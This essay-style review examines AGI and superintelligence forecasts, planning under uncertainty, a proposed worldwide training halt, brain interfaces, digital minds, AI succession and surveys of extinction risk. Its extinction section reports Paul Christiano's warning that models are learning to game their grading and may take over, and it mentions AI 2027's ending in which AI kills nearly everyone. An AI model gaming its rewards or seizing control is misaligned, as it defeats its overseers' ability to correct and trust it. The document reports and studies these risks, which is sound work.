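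Sacks now has an official role in judging that evidence. He leads the council of science advisers that will carry out the task force's risk study, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

### Planning without a date

Governments could do useful work on superintelligence without settling when it will arrive. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to pick a date to optimize around. A ministry that timed its hiring, budgets and laws for AGI in 2030 would be unprepared if it came in 2028 and would have overspent if it came in 2040. The ministry could instead use the same forecast to consider what it would need if AGI came in 2028, in 2040 or not at all, and look for actions that help in all three cases.

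Some preparations are described as robust across scenarios because they are useful whenever AGI arrives. They include having officials who can evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for talking to other countries. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if dangerous AI may come soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it not coming soon. Officials should state their timeline assumptions openly and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

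The evidence governments should act on depends on the policy. They should base security measures on what AI can do, even before anyone deploys it, and on the shorter of the plausible timelines. They should support research steadily, because laboratories and training programs take years to build. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to prepare to deliver it before then, because writing the laws, finding the money and building retraining programs may take longer than the job losses do.

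Sarma and colleagues warn against letting their triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. One reason is that people interpret the same result differently. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and people disagree about whether that is nearly half of the research or a small part of it. A trigger can still require officials to meet and review their plans, even if it can't settle what they should do.

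### When preparation pays

The case for preparing under uncertainty can be made with simple arithmetic. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparation would avert, and p the probability that the loss would otherwise occur while the preparation lasts. Preparing pays on average if

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, it pays above a probability of 1/20, or 5 percent.

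Two officials can disagree about when AGI will arrive and still agree that preparing is worth the money. Experts on the LEAP panel give roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, while AI safety leaders give an even chance by 2033. If AGI were certain to cause the loss that preparations guard against, both forecasts would justify paying for preparations that last until 2039.

However, the probability in the formula is the chance of the loss, and AGI might arrive without causing it. If only one arrival in five would cause the loss, the chance of AGI must exceed 25 percent for preparation to be worthwhile. The safety leaders' forecast exceeds that threshold, but the LEAP experts' forecast does not. Agreement on dates is therefore unnecessary only if preparation costs little enough compared with the loss.

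| Measure (invented figures, with a loss of 20) | Net cost | Share of the loss averted | Pays above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring people who can test AI systems | 1 | All | 5% |
| The same, with 0.8 of the cost recovered through everyday benefits | 0.2 | All | 1% |
| The same as the first, but half as effective | 1 | Half | 10% |
| Paying 1 a year for ten years | 10 | All | 50% |
| Halting AI development everywhere | 10 | All | 50% |
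| Halting AI development while some rivals continue | 10 | Half | 100% |

The second row shows numerically why RAND prefers robust measures. If testers also find flaws in AI that a hospital is about to buy, the value of that work covers most of their salaries before any superintelligence appears. In the fourth row, timing matters again, because a government that starts paying ten years too early has spent 10 unnecessarily.

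The last row shows why advocates of a halt insist on including every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Anyone who owned more than 16 leading AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

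Scher and colleagues accept that a worldwide halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. They think these harms matter much less than the loss it would avert. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, a halt that brings a loss of 10 is worthwhile when the chance of extinction is above 1 percent, well below the experts' estimate.

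Sarma and colleagues criticize arguments from unequal costs because a large enough loss can justify almost any expense. Strong measures may also create large dangers. For example, a government could use worldwide inspections of computers to entrench a dictatorship. If a halt carried a 10 percent chance of a disaster as bad as extinction, it would replace one 10 percent risk with another. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk, but think the present course creates more. The disagreement is then about which danger is greater, and the cost of the halt hardly matters.

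Measures that are hard to undo face another test, because a government may learn something by waiting. Suppose a halt can't be reversed and causes a loss of 10, but would avert a loss of 20 that has a 60 percent chance of occurring. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 12, so halting now passes the simple test. But suppose a warning will reveal whether the danger is real. If the warning always comes in time, the government halts only in the 60 percent of cases where it needs to, and the average loss falls to 6. If the warning always comes too late, the average loss is 12, the same as doing nothing. Waiting is better than halting now if the warning has more than a one-in-three chance of coming in time.

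Irreversibility also weighs against delay, since nobody could undo extinction or a permanent loss of control. If the chance of such a loss is 90 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the warning is more than eight-in-nine likely to come in time. The speed of AI progress therefore matters more to this decision than the date of superintelligence. If automated research took AI from useful assistant to superintelligence in a few months, officials would have little time to notice the warning and even less to negotiate a treaty.

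Cheap preparation can improve those odds. A government that already knows where the large collections of AI chips are, and has its own testers inside the companies, could act on a warning within weeks, while an unprepared one might spend a year finding the chips.

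## Who expects a posthuman future, and does anyone plan for one?

Most AI forecasts stop at superintelligence. *AI 2027* is an exception, with one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone and another in which a small group of people keeps control. Surveys about when AGI will arrive rarely include questions about what happens afterwards, so someone's forecast of AGI in 2033 doesn't show whether they expect people in 2050 to be cyborgs, extinct or living much as they do now. There is much less evidence about posthuman outcomes than about dates, and apart from *AI 2027* it comes mostly from essays, court testimony and a few surveys.

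Some people do spend money with these outcomes in mind, although their projects may not depend on them.

### Merging with machines

Altman, in *The Merge*, an essay from 2017, wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. His own case for merging was about conflict. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so people and superhuman AI would do better as one team. Without a merge, people might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

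This prediction is hard to disprove because Altman counted so many things as merging, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. In 2017 he thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, since phones were already directing what people did, but by that standard most adults have merged while remaining entirely human.

Altman still wrote in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. On May 1, 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) treats this as a reversal of his 2017 essay, but the essay and the 2026 statement are more consistent than that, since Altman had recommended merging as a way to avoid replacement.

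Elon Musk makes a similar argument for Neuralink. He fears that AI could push people into small habitats, as humans did to other primates after becoming much smarter than them. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him describing Neuralink's long-term aspiration as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". He said this again under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, when he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Neuralink's website gives a different purpose, to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*.

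The existing device fits the website's description. A robot threads fine electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the patient's intended movements into commands for a computer. *The Merge*, Vance's 2026 article for LIFE magazine, profiles the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who lost the use of his arms and legs in a 2016 accident and received the implant in January 2024. In November 2026 the company said it had worked with more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* points out that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant.

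Neuralink's implants are still far from symbiosis, by the company's own figures. An able-bodied person using a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants have reached that range and one has exceeded it, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). That is an enormous gain for someone who previously tapped a screen with a stick held in the mouth, but brain surgery would give a healthy person little more speed than a mouse already does. In 1993 Vinge thought 100 bits a second would be a useful rate for stroke patients, about ten times what the implants achieve.

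Symbiosis would also require information to flow into the brain. Neuralink has designed an implant called Blindsight to send camera images to the visual cortex. On December 3, 2026, Musk said it was coming soon, but the company had not yet tested it in people, according to *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026). His timetables for Neuralink have been unreliable. In July 2024, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, he forecast a thousand patients by 2026, but the actual number is about 30.

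Altman has co-founded a competitor named after the idea, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026 from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gives a reported valuation of roughly $850 million. The company wants to read the brain with ultrasound, which reaches many centimeters into tissue, while the electrodes in today's deepest implants reach only a few millimeters. Special proteins in the brain would make neural activity easier for the ultrasound to detect.

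Most of this technology does not exist in usable form, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Gene therapy would presumably have to deliver the proteins, and no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, one of the founders, expects the work to take many years. Merge Labs will begin with medical trials and aims in the long term to make a device that as many people as possible can use.

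Blania says he became obsessed with the project while thinking about how soon AGI might arrive, and he considers such a device "equally important as AGI itself". His belief about AGI explains why the company exists, but it is not a planning assumption, because a safe way to read the whole brain without deep surgery would be valuable to patients, and probably to many others, even if AI stopped improving. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) likewise justifies the investment by the prospect of a more natural way to use AI.

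A clearer example is Bridge Neurotech, a rival from the same nonprofit, which has raised $13.5 million for a wearable ultrasound device. Its founder, Will Biederman, makes the practical argument that nobody really wants a hole in the head. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that only about a hundred people have received any implanted brain interface in a trial.

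The sums are also small by the industry's standards. The whole Merge Labs round would cover about one day of Anthropic's supply commitments, even if those were spread over ten years. If AI companies were counting on a merge to keep people safe from superintelligence, they would presumably spend more on it. Other enthusiasts' projects are at an even earlier stage. In 2026 Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which hopes to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. At the event announcing his role, the company displayed a non-working mock-up of a headset, according to the International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

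Musk and Altman want an interface that keeps people relevant, but even a perfect one can do that only if people have something to contribute. Teams of people and computers once played better chess than computers alone, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner.

### Digital minds

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. It could be a simulation of a particular person's brain, often called an upload, or an AI that never had a body. The outcome would be posthuman if digital minds displaced people or if people gave up their bodies to join them, but not if digital minds simply lived alongside people.

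*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about digital minds, counting only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical person's. The median expert gave a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one.

| By the end of | Median chance that a digital mind exists |
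|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The surveyed experts thought brain simulations were the most likely systems to be capable of experience, but they expected ordinary machine learning to produce the first digital mind. The survey is therefore weak support for the hope of being uploaded, because most of the probability is on descendants of today's chatbots, which would not carry anyone's memories even if they had feelings.

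The experts were asked to suppose that the first digital mind is such a system and arrives by 2040. Their median estimate was that within five years digital minds would have as much combined capacity for welfare as a billion people. Companies can copy software in minutes, so even a small chance of creating one digital mind brings some chance of creating an enormous number of them.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. Eighteen of the 67 were digital minds researchers, and only seven were professional forecasters. A larger survey, which Caviola also worked on, found that AI researchers and the American public both gave an even chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. The skewed sample may therefore have had little effect on the forecast date. The lack of an agreed test for experience is a harder problem, because it may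 leave nobody able to score these forecasts, even in 2100.

Klainerman rejects the whole prospect. He argues that saying consciousness will "emerge" from a complex enough machine, without describing how, is little better than invoking the hand of God. That is a fair complaint against confident predictions. But he also thinks nobody has explained how brains give rise to experience, and without that explanation it is hard to be sure that machines can't have it.

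Anthropic has assessed the welfare of its models, published the results and started a research program on the subject. In August 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and that November it promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is cheap, and a future owner could run the models again if they turned out to matter morally.

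These measures are a hedge in Dewar's sense. They rest on the possibility that Claude is conscious, and would have little purpose if Anthropic were sure it wasn't. As of August 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged the possibility of digital minds, and of no government with a plan for them.

Philanthropists have begun to fund research. In 2026, Longview Philanthropy offered fellowships and project grants on potential AI sentience, according to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute will spend much more, over $600 million in ten years, on neuroscience research into how the brain produces experience and intelligence, though that work would be worth doing even if computers never felt anything.

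### AI as humanity's successor

Some people expect AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence and think this would be acceptable or even good. The best-known is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a Turing Award winner. He argued this in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Sutton argues that succession by AI, or by people whom technology has greatly enhanced, is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority runs the world, so nobody can enforce a decision to stop. In his view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not halt at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. Sutton adds that people can choose whether to be proud of their successors as offspring or horrified by them as strangers.

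Sutton's argument gives no date, and its last step, from intelligence to power, is the most doubtful. The most intelligent people rarely run countries, and a machine could be brilliant without wanting anything for itself. But Musk's example of the other primates supports Sutton, because a large enough gap in intelligence did give one species control over the rest. More importantly, something can be inevitable and still be bad, so the case for welcoming succession must depend on the value of the successors.

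Critics object that AI successors might lack consciousness or important human values. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilization of technological marvels that contains no conscious beings, and compared it to "a Disneyland without children". If AI has no experiences, replacing people with it would leave nobody to enjoy the result. Yudkowsky argued in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that even conscious successors could be a disaster. A mind that inherited every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of one ideal moment. On this view, comparing AI to children is misleading, because children inherit most of their parents' nature, while an AI inherits only what its makers manage to put into it.

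A defender of succession could reply that people's values have changed a great deal over the centuries, and that few would want their ancestors to have frozen them. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that successors share our present values exactly, but it does not address the possibility of a successor with no recognizable values at all. Sutton's argument about power does not guarantee that the winners would have any.

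It is unclear how many people in AI agree with Sutton. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, often appears on lists of supporters, but the main evidence about him comes from Musk. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified in 2026 that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said that when he objected, Page called him a "specieist", someone biased toward his own species. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. His version deserves some caution because he was describing a conversation from about eleven years earlier, in a lawsuit in which his reasons for founding OpenAI mattered.

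No large AI company says its goal is to replace humanity, but succession could happen without anyone intending it. If Sutton is right, ordinary competition is enough to bring it about, and a company that only wants to sell better software contributes as much as one that wants AI to replace humanity. The absence of plans for succession is therefore poor evidence that it won't happen.

### Extinction and loss of control

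People who think AI may kill or overpower humanity usually argue that its makers can't reliably give it the aims they intend. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, gave a version of this argument at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said that training rewards models for high scores, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

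Christiano's warning carries weight because he knows the training methods well and has not always been so alarmed. But "high risk" could mean 15 percent or 60, and a planner would want to know which. A takeover is also different from extinction. Christiano's 2023 post *My Views on "Doom"* puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 percent.

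Survey estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard book talk a version of this question, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked AI systems the original.

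| Who answered | How they could answer | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Any number | 5% |
| 89 people before a talk at Harvard, March 2026 | One of seven ranges, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
| The same people after the talk | Same | 60–80% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Any number, plus a range | 10% |

The researchers' median answer was 5 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. The question also combines human extinction with loss of control, so someone who expects people to live comfortably under machines that make every important decision could answer 50 percent while seeing little chance of extinction.

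When Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the question that didn't mention a cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Mentioning a concrete cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

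The answer format can matter far more. College graduates' estimates differed almost a millionfold between two ways of asking. That is about the difference between a 5 percent risk, which would make AI one of the most urgent problems in the world, and a risk of one in 20 million, which hardly anyone would bother with.

Several features of the Harvard survey push answers up. Respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the question told them to assume that nobody would seriously interfere with AI companies. They then picked from seven ranges. Someone with no idea who picked the middle range would answer 40 to 60 percent, while the median researcher's 5 percent is on the border between the lowest two.

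The talk had a smaller effect than the medians suggest. The median could only move from one answer range to the next, which shows up as a 20-point jump, but the mean rose by about six points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and the rest didn't change them. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with him even though they answered anonymously.

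Estimates from Kauk's language models varied much less than people's do. The middle 90 percent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, and 88 percent of their answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. Estimates rose somewhat with price, from about 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13 percent for the most expensive. Price is only a rough measure of capability, and the models had probably learned from the published surveys, so this trend does not establish that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately. Kauk does not regard the models' answers as independent judgments. They may still influence opinion, because people who ask chatbots about the risk will get similar answers, although human experts have never reached a consensus.

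Klainerman says it is irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone. He expects self-improving AI to face the same difficulty as artificial life, where chemists have made many of the components of a living cell but can't get them to work together and sustain one another. The comparison is a reasonable argument against assuming that the last step will be easy. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because AI could become dangerous while still depending on human help. People are supplying it with electricity, chips and research staff, and they have strong commercial reasons to continue.

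A broad statement about the danger of AI has attracted much more agreement than any estimate of its probability. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. 70 percent of American voters agreed with it in a poll that July, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The statement is easy to sign because it includes no probability and commits nobody to any action.

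Nobody can prepare for life after extinction, so all the planning for it aims at prevention. Some organizations' plans clearly depend on the assumption that superintelligence is dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of which Soares is president, would have no reason to propose a worldwide halt if it thought superintelligence would be harmless. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, would hardly change under that assumption.

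Musk also told the court that SpaceX was "life insurance for life as we know it". A settlement on Mars might survive a pandemic or a nuclear war on Earth. It would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, since anything able to defeat humanity could presumably also reach Mars.

The AI companies are in between. Anthropic would have had less reason to accept its November training delay if its leaders considered AI harmless. But its sales do not depend on AI being dangerous. If AI were harmless, the company could offer the same models to the same customers, probably sooner.

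## By what social mechanisms does a speculative scenario become an expected outcome?

Speculative scenarios become expected outcomes partly because machines improve. Anyone who watched AI help prove famous theorems in 2026 had good reason to expect more of it than people did ten years earlier. But Good and Vinge persuaded some readers decades before any machine could do such things, and DeepMind's first investors funded a company with no product. Sociologists of expectations study how promises about unbuilt technologies attract money, staff and official attention. They developed most of their theories on other technologies, such as missiles and nuclear power, so it is worth asking what evidence from AI would count against each theory.

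### From a promise to a requirement

In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described a cycle that begins when researchers promise that a technology will do something useful. If funders and colleagues accept the promise, they put it on an agenda and treat it as a task that somebody has to complete. The researchers gain money and some protection from demands for quick results, but they now have to deliver what they promised. Their early results then support the next promise. Once a goal is on the agenda, a laboratory that ignores it seems to be falling behind, so the cycle can continue without anyone lying.

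OpenAI's research targets fit this pattern. OpenAI announced its AI research intern on schedule in September 2026, and its next target is an automated researcher by March 2028. The theory would be weaker if companies could drop such targets without consequences, or if they set targets only for things they could already do. OpenAI may have done the second, since it wrote its own definition of an intern.

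Spending makes a promise harder to abandon. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this leads to "lock-in", because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments have a similar effect, because the company now needs the revenue growth that it expected when it signed the contracts.

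Investors cannot calculate the odds of an event that has never happened. The German sociologist Jens Beckert argued in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that they rely instead on "fictional expectations". *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021), a study of long-term energy scenarios, explains that, in Beckert's account, people add assumptions to the known facts until they have a convincing story, then act as if it were true. "Fictional" here does not mean false. On this view, economic forecasts are mainly useful for coordinating people. If a chipmaker, a power company and a bank share the same expectations for 2030, each can invest without waiting for the others.

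In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, in a round led by SoftBank. Belsunces Gonçalves says the round's explicit purpose was AGI research and describes it as the largest ever raised by a private technology startup. Investors had no past data from which to estimate the return on AGI, so they had to rely on a story instead. However, OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users, and some investors may have thought that ordinary software sales would justify the price.

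In November 2026, AI shares fell steeply in the same weeks that forecasters brought forward their dates for superintelligence. If stories about superintelligence were setting the prices of AI companies, those prices should have risen. Bond investors also showed little sign of confidently expecting explosive growth. Beckert's theory could still be right about investors in general, but they were probably acting on a story about profits.

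### Shared visions of the future

In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented themselves as responsible managers of a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. Jasanoff and Kim called such visions sociotechnical imaginaries. A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology would make possible, and that institutions support and keep restating in public.

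In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for an imaginary of AGI in two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Barkett compared them closely, reasoning that habits shared by two competitors with such different personalities probably come from the position they both hold.

Barkett found four habits that Altman and Amodei share in their writing. Both distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions. Amodei, for example, criticizes AI leaders who sound like prophets, then describes a doubled human lifespan and the defeat of most diseases. Both present AGI as the next step in history and leave out the companies and investors who chose to pursue it. Altman reduces decades of disputed research to three words, "deep learning worked". Both admit risks without letting them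 change the conclusion. Both also describe a future that depends on companies like their own, but hardly mention customers, competitors or profits.

Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett picked them because they were of the same kind. Hopeful essays by AI executives may resemble each other simply because they follow the conventions of the genre. Barkett accepts that the analysis can't show whether readers were persuaded, so the essays are evidence only of an attempt to create a shared vision.

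If heading a company forces these habits on people, they should persist in Amodei's later essays. But in 2026 he called for a slowdown and for government to have the power to block training, so this time the risks did change his conclusion. The last habit may have survived, since he still opposes a full pause, and companies like Anthropic keep their central role in the future he describes.

It is also doubtful that any vision of superintelligence is widely shared. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI does today. MIRI warns of extinction, Andreessen wants to accelerate AI development, and DAIR wants communities to be free to refuse harmful systems. Jasanoff and Kim's definition covers only desirable futures, so it excludes MIRI's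 vision of extinction.

Believers tend to share a sense that the outcome is inevitable, an idea older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) goes back to the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AGI to transform society differ from skeptics mainly in their assumptions about intelligence and history. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether progress speeds up or levels off. Knowing how today's models work helps answer these questions but doesn't settle them.

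### Machines that work on screen

A film can show an invention working reliably and people using it as if it were normal, whereas a real prototype can break down in front of investors. David Kirby, who studies science in film, called these fictional inventions "diegetic prototypes" in a 2010 paper (diegetic means existing within the world of the story). He found that some technical advisers deliberately used films to create demand for them. John Underkoffler, for instance, designed the gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report* (2002), then helped found a company to build real ones.

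The clearest AI case is *Her*, which Altman alluded to when OpenAI demonstrated its talking version of ChatGPT. The film may have convinced some engineers that people would enjoy long, intimate conversations with a computer, though it didn't give them the idea of talking to one, because Apple had released Siri two years before the film. Kirby's explanation would be weaker if OpenAI had settled on the product's personality for other reasons and added the allusion afterwards. Internal design records could show whether this happened, but OpenAI has not published them.

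Superintelligence is harder to demonstrate on film. A film can show a convincing voice assistant because the audience knows what a good conversation sounds like, but it can't show reasoning that no human could have written, which is the problem Campbell pointed out to Vinge.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear a false rumor that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. A prediction can fulfill itself only if the outcome depends on what people do, and Merton noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

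Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) describes a more subtle case in finance. In the 1970s, traders in Chicago began using a new formula to price stock options. It matched market prices poorly at first, then more closely, partly because traders were using it. After the crash of 1987, the match worsened again. MacKenzie concluded that using a theory can make it more or less accurate.

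Sarma and colleagues discuss a closer parallel to AI in Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then planned around it, and companies worked to keep pace because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". But the industry could keep to that schedule only because it was physically possible. If aircraft makers had agreed to double the speed of airliners every two years, they would soon have failed. Similarly, a widely shared AGI forecast can bring AGI forward only if AGI is possible.

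AI companies' belief in a race is the best candidate for a self-fulfilling forecast. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe AGI is coming have a strong reason to try to build it first. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is direct evidence of this, since it argued for starting a laboratory because someone would build AGI anyway. A guest on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* says that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition" the race, meaning that they make a fiction real by spreading it.

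But ordinary profits could explain much of the race. If companies would have spent as much on AI that only wrote code and answered customers' questions, the AGI forecast made little difference. Both explanations could also be true, as OpenAI may have started because of the forecast and grown because of its sales.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, and Merton called such forecasts "suicidal" prophecies. If a warning led governments to slow AI development, the warning's predicted date would be wrong. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters and AI laboratories share friends and incentives, so many of them may make the same mistake at once.

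### Certainty at a distance

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie suggested that the people most certain about a technology are close to it but don't build it. The engineers knew how many assumptions lay behind a missile's stated accuracy. Opponents of the missiles had their own reasons for doubt. Officials who supported the program and relied on the engineers' figures had the fewest doubts. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough" because uncertainty is lowest in this middle group. He sketched the trough roughly from his research and did not measure it.

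A claim can lose its uncertainty as people repeat it, as happened with the extinction statement of May 2023, which gave no probability. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity". Fisher and Severini object that this made a divided field sound unanimous. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mostly in temperament, and has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

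*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019 and on documents going back to the 1950s. The specialists disagreed about what AI is. They worried that hype would raise expectations they could not meet, but many admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding. Galanos also found that few specialists had taken part in the debates that shaped public opinion and government policy, where well-known people without technical training had more influence.

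The admissions are fairly good evidence, because researchers have little reason to say they exaggerated if they didn't. But the interviews took place in one country before ChatGPT existed, and they concerned AI in general, not superintelligence. The historical part of the thesis also gives reason to doubt that promises always grow. Early researchers promised machines that think, while their funders mostly wanted useful tools for industry and the military. Over the decades the field moved toward what the funders wanted. Galanos argues that hype moves from one social group to another rather than simply rising and collapsing as the phrase "AI winter" suggests.

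By 2026 MacKenzie's sketch fitted AI less well. Several of the most alarmed people, including Hinton and Christiano, had built the technology. The sketch would place Eli Lifland, who studies AI companies from outside, near the point of greatest certainty, yet in December 2025 his range for automated coding ran from 2027 to 2085. On the other hand, Redwood Research knew of nobody at Anthropic, apart from two of its founders, who expected powerful AI by the company's official date. A proper test would be to ask engineers, executives, investors and officials the same question and compare how wide their ranges are.

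### How *AI 2027* traveled

*AI 2027* began as a forecast in the form of a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as the decision-makers, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. A fictional company called OpenBrain stands in for the real leader of the AI race.

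*AI 2027* takes the form of a story because most claims about the future are too vague to check. Kokotajlo had some success with this method in 2021, when his scenario correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo's later grading of *AI 2027* showed that concrete details make a forecast easier to score.

A detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. The story has to pick one thing that happens at every step. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Readers who find every step plausible may not notice how quickly the combined probability falls. Kokotajlo and colleagues did say that their scenario was only one of many possible futures.

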